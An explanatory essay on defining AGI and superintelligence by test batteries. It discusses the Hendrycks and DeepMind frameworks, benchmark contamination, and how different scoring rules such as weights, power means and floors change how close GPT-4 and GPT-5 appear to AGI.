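# Defining AGI and superintelligence by test scores, and what the scores leave out

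## What it means to define general intelligence by a test score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains. Both terms contrast with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Companies name AGI as their goal, governments worry about who will build it first, and a few researchers think it already exists. There is still no agreed rule for deciding whether a system qualifies.

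A score-based definition of general intelligence sets a passing score on a task battery, which is a broad set of tests covering many abilities. A continuity definition also requires the system to keep, use and build on what happens to it over time, as a person does when they get better at a new job over their first week.

### Where the terms come from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates back to at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that new technologies could set off an arms race and upset the balance between military powers. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included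 managing a mine and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain, be "conscious", or have any other competence their work did not require. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in that work, but he did not propose a test or a numerical threshold for it.

AI researchers got the phrase from another source. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Shane Legg coined it in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud, for a book that Ben Goertzel was planning to publish. Legg is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly his own recollection. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin, who edited it, admitted that the term was not fully well defined. They loosely described it as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control"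 that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created.

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition includes self-understanding and learning after creation, which a set of questions given on a fixed date need not test. They also disliked the rival phrase "human-level intelligence" because people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine built very differently. Many later definitions have still used humans as the standard.

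The philosopher Bostrom (1997) defined "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue. The definition compares the intellect with the best people rather than typical ones, but Bostrom did not quantify "much smarter".

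### Score, work, learning and continuity

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest score-based definition. It counts a system as AGI if its abilities "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". That sentence alone is hardly easier to apply than Gubrud's, but the paper then divides cognition into ten abilities, adapts tests that psychologists use on people, and adds the results into an "AGI Score" on which 100% signifies AGI. The bar also depends on which people the system is compared with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as proficient at most cognitive tasks as the most competent humans, which is a far higher bar.

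OpenAI defines AGI by economic output. Its Charter, covered in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An exam can't directly show whether a system meets that definition. That takes evidence from workplaces, and somebody has to decide which work is valuable and how much of it counts as "most". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that such a definition reduces scientific and social questions to a purely economic measure. OpenAI does not always repeat the Charter's wording. In April 2026 its chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), promising that AGI would benefit all of humanity without defining it.

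François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants to measure learning instead of accomplishment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarizes his view of intelligence as "the efficiency of acquiring skill on novel tasks". A score-based definition would treat two students with the same mark in Russian as equals, even if one had taken lessons for a year and the other for ten. Chollet's definition would rate the first student higher.

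*Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) sets one of the more demanding requirements for continuity over time. It argues that the path to superintelligence depends on a missing capacity to "construct, revise, and act within internal simulations of possible worlds across latent time". This means the system must keep a working picture of its situation, run it forward to see what might happen, and correct it when events turn out otherwise. Yuan and Chua consider prediction, long-term memory and active learning all necessary, and they regard an AGI without any one of them as incomplete. They propose some tests but do not support their argument with experiments. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) sets a more modest requirement, meant for judging AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) rather than for defining AGI. It says an agent should "maintain and update a coherent model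 of entities, agents, and states across extended interaction".

These definitions can overlap. The battery of Hendrycks and colleagues tests long-term memory, including whether a system can learn a person's preferences or corrections and apply them "consistently and unprompted over time". So a score can cover some continuity if the designers include it in the battery and the test conditions allow the system to demonstrate it.

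Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on which definition is used. Aguilera Briones tested a simplified claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under the human test battery or the learning-efficiency approach, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual results deserve some caution. Still, it is hard to dispute that these definitions measure different quantities and that more evidence about the system will not make them agree.

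### What a language model keeps from Monday to Tuesday

Most of these systems have a large language model at their core. The model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Further rounds of training favour helpful answers and completed tasks. Once the developer stops training and releases the model, the weights ordinarily stay the same until the developer issues a new version, however many people use the model.

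The context window, which is the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time, varies from one use to the next. It holds the user's request, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the model's own output. The software clears the window when the session ends, so the next session begins with the same weights but no record of the previous one, unless something outside the model has saved it.

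Suppose an accountant uses such a model as an assistant. On Monday she tells it that one client, a bakery, wants its reports in euros and never longer than a page. On Tuesday she asks for the bakery's quarterly report and does not mention either preference.

If Monday's session is still open, the accountant's instruction is still in the context window, and the assistant can produce a one-page report in euros. This is in-context learning, in which a model improves by using information in the window while its weights stay unchanged. A model may, for example, learn an invented notation from a few examples and use it correctly for the rest of the session. But if the accountant closed the session on Monday night, the assistant no longer has the instruction, and Tuesday's report may well run to four pages in dollars.

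Now suppose that on Monday the assistant saved a line about the bakery to a file, and on Tuesday the software copies that line into the new window, so the report comes out right. The assistant has persistent memory, meaning information from earlier sessions that the system itself can store and use later. Its weights have not changed, so if someone deletes the file, the preference is lost. Real systems use more elaborate stores, such as databases that software searches for relevant passages, but according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, each of them covers only part of what continuity over time requires.

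How much such a system retains depends on what it writes down. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) describes an agent for which this is true in an extreme form. At each turn $n$ the agent receives only the task, its own notes from the turn before and the latest observation. From these it produces new notes and an action:

$$M_w(\text{task},\ \text{notes}_{n-1},\ \text{latest observation}) \rightarrow (\text{notes}_n,\ \text{action}_n)$$

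$M_w$ is the model with weights $w$. The notes have an index $n$ because they change at every turn, and the weights have none because they stay fixed while the agent works. The agent loses anything from an earlier turn that it leaves out of its notes. The notes also start empty with each new task, so the accountant would have an agent with persistent memory only if somebody kept Monday's notes and supplied them on Tuesday.

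Online learning, also called continual learning, is a lasting change in what a system can do, made by its experience in use. In its plainest form the weights themselves change. Yuan and Chua write such a step into their proposed design:

$$(\phi, \theta, \psi, \omega) \leftarrow U(\phi, \theta, \psi, \omega;\ \delta_t, r_t)$$

The four Greek letters on the left stand for the adjustable numbers in the parts of the system that compress memories, interpret the situation, predict, and choose actions. After each action, the system measures the mismatch $\delta_t$ between what it expected and what happened, records the reward $r_t$, and uses the update rule $U$ to revise all four sets of numbers. Such an assistant could get the bakery's report right on Tuesday without an open session or a file. After a year in the office, it might also be better at guessing what a new client would want, which it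 couldn't learn from notes about the bakery.

The line between memory and learning is not perfectly sharp. If Monday's file contains a procedure for reconciling the bakery's accounts, the assistant can use it on Tuesday to do something it could not do on Monday morning, and some people would call that learning. Someone who marks only Tuesday's report also cannot tell whether the assistant relied on an open session, a saved note or a change in its weights to produce it.

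Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. Yuan and Chua describe it as the capacity to "reason strategically about its own nature and the context of its deployment". In the accountant's office, an assistant with situational awareness could work out that it is a language model and that its context window will be empty after the session closes in the evening, and so save the bakery's preference without being asked. Some of this knowledge can come from training, such as the fact that it is a language model. The rest, such as today's date or who is asking, has to reach it through the window or its tools. The term refers to what information the system has about itself and whether it can use it, and does not imply consciousness. Situational awareness is also separate from memory, since an ordinary filing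 system keeps every document for decades but has no information about what it is.

### Why anyone wants a score

A test score is easier to apply than other definitions of AGI, though an exam may miss a lot. Two honest judges could apply Goertzel and Pennachin's "reasonable degree of self-understanding" to the same system and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also complain that the criteria for AGI shift each time machines master something people had thought needed human intellect. A threshold written down in advance makes such shifts visible.

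A score also lets outsiders check a developer's claim. Burnell and colleagues want test items that developers never see, so that the items stay out of training, and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Others can also repeat the test, which is important because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a generative system's results on the same task can vary wildly between attempts. If people take the same test with the same instructions and tools, the score places the system within the range of human performance, and anyone can compare it with last year's model or a competitor's. Regulators and people drafting contracts can refer to such a number, whereas a phrase like "reasonable degree" is too vague to be much use to them.

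In 2025 David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, told Science News (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*) that the benchmark results companies publish give reasonable information for comparing models but little about what the models can do in the real world.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people routinely take results across a collection of benchmarks as evidence for or against "general" intelligence. That inference needs support, which makes it difficult to treat a score as a definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this as a question of external validity, which is whether a measurement corresponds to the real thing it is supposed to capture. Aguilera Briones adds that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" already depends on unstated decisions about which humans, which tasks, and what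 access and effort the test allows, and that those decisions largely determine the result.

Examiners can usually leave many abilities untested in human candidates. Someone who does well in a demanding written exam can almost always remember the next day what a client said, so nobody tests for it. A language model might do just as well in the exam but lose the client's instruction when the session closes, so reaching the score may not show what people mean by general intelligence.

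## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare with

Anyone who defines AGI or superintelligence by test scores first has to decide which abilities to test and which people to compare the systems with.

### Ten abilities taken from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Raymond Cattell separated the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from knowledge a person already has. John Horn added more abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results that arranged the abilities in layers.

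The psychologists found these abilities by factor analysis, which starts with a large group of people who have each taken many tests. People with high vocabulary scores also tend to know a lot of general facts, but they are not so reliably quick at finding every "x" on a page of print. The analyst looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. In the simplest version, the score of person $i$ on test $j$ is

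$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jm} f_{im} + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is how much of factor $k$ the person has, the loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything peculiar to that person's attempt at that test. If two tests share only one factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a standardized scale, their scores should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst finds the loadings that best fit the correlations, then names each factor, for example "working memory", based on which tests depend strongly on it. The factors correlate with one another too, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them to produce a hierarchy, with narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom and broad abilities above them.

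Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the best-validated model of human cognition and note that nearly all the major intelligence tests given one-to-one have followed it since around 2000. They also cite published criticism of it. Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ, a limitation that matters more for machines than for people. If everyone in the sample could do something equally well, their scores would not vary and no factor would appear, so the model of cognition could omit an ability that practically all adults share and a language model lacks.

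The battery has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | A sample task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual |
| Mathematics | Find the probability that one of several dice shows a six |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards from "right" or "wrong" after each try |
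| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of a person met yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

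Each ability has smaller parts, each worth a share of the score. General knowledge, for example, gives 2% each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. In science, a system earns 1% for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2% for any two, so it can get full marks without knowing any biology. A top mark of 5 in the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school, is enough to show proficiency in chemistry if the examiner also checks that the system has not memorized the answers.

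Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave the choice of questions open. They use some existing question sets, mostly as minimum requirements. For example, a system needs more than 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, to earn the marks for common sense, but that score alone is not enough. An examiner can write new questions or use whatever test is best at the time, which should keep the definition usable after today's question sets are out of date. The instructions also set conditions for particular tasks, such as forbidding web search for common sense but allowing it for current affairs. However, two examiners can give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether an examiner's judgement was reasonable, which brings back some of the disagreement that a score was supposed to remove.

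The "well-educated adult" standard is higher than it sounds. Scoring 100% requires mastering everything in the battery, which a college degree does not guarantee. A historian who has forgotten her calculus would score below 100%. The battery leaves out physical skills and specialist job knowledge, but it gives 3% for generating images and short videos, and few well-educated adults could make a video of a given subject without filming it.

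### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research for their list, including brain imaging and studies of patients. They treat eight faculties as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, holding back impulses and switching approach). The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight. The list has no separate faculty for mathematics. It does have one for learning, which Hendrycks and colleagues cover mainly under long-term memory storage.

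Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They present this as a hypothesis and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

Their protocol has three steps. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and independently audited, and each should target a particular ability. They should also vary in format, because a format such as multiple choice can raise or lower a score on its own.

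Next the examiners give the same tasks to people under the same conditions. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). Burnell and colleagues want to capture the wide range of human ability but also predict performance on real work, which draws on knowledge people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

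Finally, the examiners calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty $k$:

$$P_k = 100 \times \frac{\text{people who score below the system on faculty } k}{\text{people in the sample}}$$

This gives a percentile for each of the ten faculties. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize such a system further, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

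If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but many competent adults would still fall below the median on at least one. The protocol also remains a plan, since the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems.

### Typical adults, top professionals and forecast dates

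An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), rates systems on two scales, performance and generality, instead of setting a single pass mark. On the performance scale, an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The generality scale separates systems for one narrow task from systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only emerging. The paper does not provide a set of tests for placing systems on these scales.

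A percentile means little unless the comparison group is specified. *Levels of AGI* compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework compares them with adults who have a secondary education, whatever their occupation. Suppose one adult in two hundred is an accountant. A system could outperform 99% of adults at preparing accounts and still be worse than every accountant, because all the accountants could be in the remaining 1%. The two comparison groups would be nearly the same for chatting or reading a map, but very different for skilled work.

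The most demanding definitions compare the system with top professionals in every occupation. No human could meet this standard, since nobody is an excellent lawyer, translator, accountant and chemist at once. Some people would therefore prefer to call a system that met it a superintelligence.

This choice can greatly affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, used a demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). To count as AGI, a system has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of past predictions) in 2047.

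The public forecasting site Metaculus asks easier questions, which depend on short lists of set tasks. In July 2026 its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Changing the question on one site therefore moves the date by about four years, and the date for the institute's definition is some 15 to 18 years later still. The definition doesn't explain all of that second gap, because the institute surveyed a chosen panel, while Metaculus collects predictions from anyone who signs up, about 1,800 people on one question and 1,900 on the other. The two Metaculus dates are easier to compare with each other, though the two groups may not be the same people.

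### When the model has already seen the test

When a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data may include exam questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect recall of the answers instead of the ability being tested. It can happen by accident, but Hendrycks and colleagues also accuse AI companies of sometimes training on material nearly identical to the tests to improve their scores. The researchers recommend checking for contamination by rewording the questions or substituting new ones of the same kind. The usual sign of contamination is a drop in the score.

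Burnell and colleagues rely more on secrecy because many of the best existing tests are fully public, and they do not think those tests can reliably measure a model's cognitive abilities. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, combines the two approaches. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, its makers published 2,700 questions and kept a further set private to check whether models had become too well adapted to the public ones. They also say that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI.

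However, secrecy makes errors harder to find. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with the scientific literature and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse could check the answers because the questions were public. With a private exam, everyone depends on the auditor to catch mistakes. A wrong answer key also lowers the score of a model that answers correctly, and a near-perfect score on the faulty questions would be a reason to suspect contamination.

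### Tests that measure something else

Even with fresh questions and a correct answer key, a test can miss the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. Burnell and colleagues give the example of testing a system's memory for historical events. If the system can search the web, the test measures how well it searches.

They found that existing tests had the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, were offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes how the winners gave eight leading models questions in mathematics,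 logic and factual knowledge. Because a model can say it is unsure and still answer, they examined whether models that recognized their own uncertainty then declined to answer. The description comes from the winners' own company, so it is better evidence of what GAUGE is meant to measure than of how well it does so.

Another prizewinner had thought about the same problem. Asking a model how confident it is may produce a number that has no effect on what the model does, argues zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. He suggests making it bet. Suppose a model gains $g$ points for a right answer, loses $l$ for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If it wants the highest expected score, it should answer only when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

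$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, answering implies that the model is more than 75% confident. This holds only if the model acts to maximize its expected score, so the bet tests both its confidence and whether it acts this way.

Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won zxsimon and his partner the prize for executive functions. In one game, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. This looks like a failure to change plans, but zxsimon acknowledges that a poor score can reflect the prompt as well as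 the ability, since a prompt may not get a model's best effort. He also acknowledges that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results across different prompts.

In November 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a second competition and a test of whether models answer easy questions reliably. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four related versions, and 432 of the questions are private. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.6% when a model had to get all four versions right across repeated attempts.

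The related versions guard well against memorized answers, but what the score measures is less clear. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A developer could probably raise the score a lot by improving the model's vision, without making the model more consistent when it reads a contract.

### Human abilities, machine abilities and missing human scores

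Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably not be relevant to machines. Speed is a good example. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score and include tasks such as saying "hello" immediately after reading an instruction. A person's response time depends partly on their nervous system, but the response time of a model in a distant data centre also depends on the hardware and the network connection. Burnell and colleagues therefore measure speed separately from their ten faculties.

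Reading raises a similar difficulty. People read with their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives text as tokens and doesn't have to make out the letters. Burnell and colleagues respond that an AGI should at minimum understand a text as well as a person who sees it on a page. Machines can also have abilities with no human counterpart, such as sensing distance with laser pulses, and these have no obvious place in a list of human faculties.

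A deeper problem is that the borrowed categories come from factor analysis of differences between people, and differences between models may follow another pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI capabilities rise together as training compute increases. An analyst who gave the battery to a hundred models might therefore find one large factor for the scale of training and little sign of the ten human abilities.

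The authors mainly argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nowhere else to start. Burnell and colleagues add that they judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and that they expect to revise the list. These arguments are reasonable if the purpose is to compare results, but they don't show that a weakness in one human faculty will affect a machine's other work as it would a person's.

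Comparing AI systems with people requires human results, which are often missing. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's puzzles, lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues do take some of their thresholds from exams that people sit. They note that a 5 in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher, but that percentile ranks the candidate among pupils who chose to take the exam, not among adults in general.

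The Kaggle competitions have not yet filled this gap. All five people who tried Turn Bench's battle games, in which the player has to discover which creatures beat which, found them trivial, but five people are too few to establish a percentile. For Humanity's First Exam, Rojas reports results only for models. People make careless mistakes too. Someone who got 97% of the questions right, with the mistakes falling at random, would answer all four versions correctly in about 89% of the families on a single run. The models' 85.6% could be slightly worse than human performance, or better if people get bored and miscount.

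## Combining the scores and setting the pass mark

An examiner who has given a system ten scores still needs a rule for turning them into a verdict. People who agree on every score can reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules.

### The marks of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues used their battery to grade two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth up to 10 marks.

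| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Both models scored zero on memory storage because neither kept anything appreciable from one session to the next.

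These marks are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and nobody seems to have published marks for a later model graded in the same way. In 2025 the researchers thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without new marks it is hard to say how close later models have come. GPT-5's marks are still useful for comparing scoring rules because they are very high in some abilities and very low in others, which researchers call a jagged profile.

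### Equal and unequal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Their choice has some odd effects. GPT-5 earned 4 points for transcribing speech, as many as it earned for everything it could do with images and twice the maximum for knowing history.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, namely that all ten abilities matter equally. He would give more weight to abilities that are central to human intelligence:

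$$w_i = \lambda\,\tilde{g}_i + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{s}_i, \qquad 0.6 \le \lambda \le 0.9$$

Here $\tilde{g}_i$ reflects how strongly ability $i$ depends on the general factor at the top of psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities. The other term, $\tilde{s}_i$, reflects a judgement about how much the other abilities depend on this one. Each set of numbers adds up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

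His sample weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, mainly because its best subjects count for more. They raise GPT-4's score from 27% to about 30%.

Reynolds objects to equal weights partly because a system with no memory storage can do well under them. But a system that scored zero on memory storage and 100% on everything else would get 93% with his own sample weights, compared with 90% with equal weights. He presents his weights only as a starting point, and he has a separate test for memory. Changing the weights would do little about such a system anyway, because memory storage would need more than half of the total weight to bring its score below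 50%.

### Means that penalize weak abilities

In a weighted average, a high mark in one ability can make up for a low mark in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers this a mistake, because a system could look general while failing completely at something essential. He proposes using the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

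$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. Lower exponents give low scores more influence. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of all $n$ scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

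With $p = 0.5$, the examiner takes the square root of every score, averages the roots and squares the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores, written as fractions, add up to about 7.005. Their average is 0.7005, which squares to 0.49, so GPT-5 gets 49%. Low scores have more influence because raising a score from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.32 to the sum of the roots, while raising one from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05.

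The table applies five rules to GPT-5 and to the imaginary system that lacks only memory storage. The last column shows the memory-storage score that a system with full marks in everything else would need to reach 95% overall.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Perfect except for memory storage | Memory storage needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57% | 90% | 50% |
| Reynolds's sample weights | 64% | 93% | 29% |
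| Power mean, $p = 0.5$ | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI. All five rules give the same result at that mark, since a system can only average 100% by getting full marks in every ability. The weights therefore can't change whether a system counts as AGI, only how far from it the system seems to be.

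A prediction market called *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* sets a lower pass mark, counting any score above 95% as AGI. With equal weights, a system could then qualify with little more than half marks for memory storage and full marks elsewhere. The geometric mean would require only slightly more, even though it gives a system with no memory storage 0% instead of 90%. The choice between the two rules therefore matters much more for a system that lacks an ability entirely than for one that is moderately weak in it.

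The geometric mean is also sensitive to small differences in grading. If an examiner gave GPT-5 one mark out of ten for memory storage instead of none, its equal-weight score would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%. Two careful examiners could easily disagree about one mark. Fourati sees some of this sensitivity as an advantage, because he thinks improvements in the weakest abilities should count most. He simulated a version of GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage and welcomed the large rise in its score.

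### The area under the curve

Fourati doesn't settle on one exponent. He calculates the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

Plotting the power mean against $p$ gives a curve, and $A$ is the area under it divided by its width. The curve is flat for a system with the same score in every ability, because all the averages agree, and falls steeply towards the left for a system with a jagged profile. Fourati reports that $A$ is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

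He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published 57%, and replaces each zero with a very small number so that the formula works for negative exponents. This replacement changes the results, for example by raising GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. With the published marks and a true zero, the area for GPT-5 is about 22%. The system that lacks only memory storage gets about 36%, the most any system can get with a true zero in one of the ten abilities.

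Fourati argues that the area is more realistic than the ordinary average because it is closer to results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 had scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of Chollet's puzzles, and GPT-4 had scored about 6% on another difficult test. This is weak evidence, because a score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and scores on an easier set could have matched the ordinary average instead.

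The same choice of rule comes up within each ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes full marks for deduction and a zero for adaptation, the card-sorting task. When Fourati combined the parts of each ability with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning fell from 70% to 19% and its hearing from 60% to almost nothing. An examiner who prefers a strict rule also has to decide how small a part to apply it to, because almost any system or person will score zero on something if the parts are small enough.

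### Floors and conditions that must all hold

A floor is a minimum score for one ability or task, which a system has to reach however well it does elsewhere. A definition can require a conjunction of floors, meaning that a system counts as AGI only if it reaches all of them.

Metaculus uses conjunctions in both of its questions about general AI. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

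- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which require working out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
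- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The question describes these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition only about a quarter of the students reach the 75th percentile. The site later gave the question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

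*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on the betting site Manifold, gives the conditions. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it. It also has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. On a large set of exam questions, it needs "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy across all tasks".

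The last condition combines a floor for each subject with a minimum average, and a system can meet either one without meeting the other. In an exam with ten subjects, a system that scores 100% in nine and 0% in the tenth averages 90% but fails the floor. A system that scores 75% in every subject meets the floor but fails the average. One that scores 92% in nine subjects and 75% in the tenth passes both. If an examiner applied this condition to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, the system without memory storage would fail despite its 90% average, and GPT-5 would fall below the floor in seven abilities.

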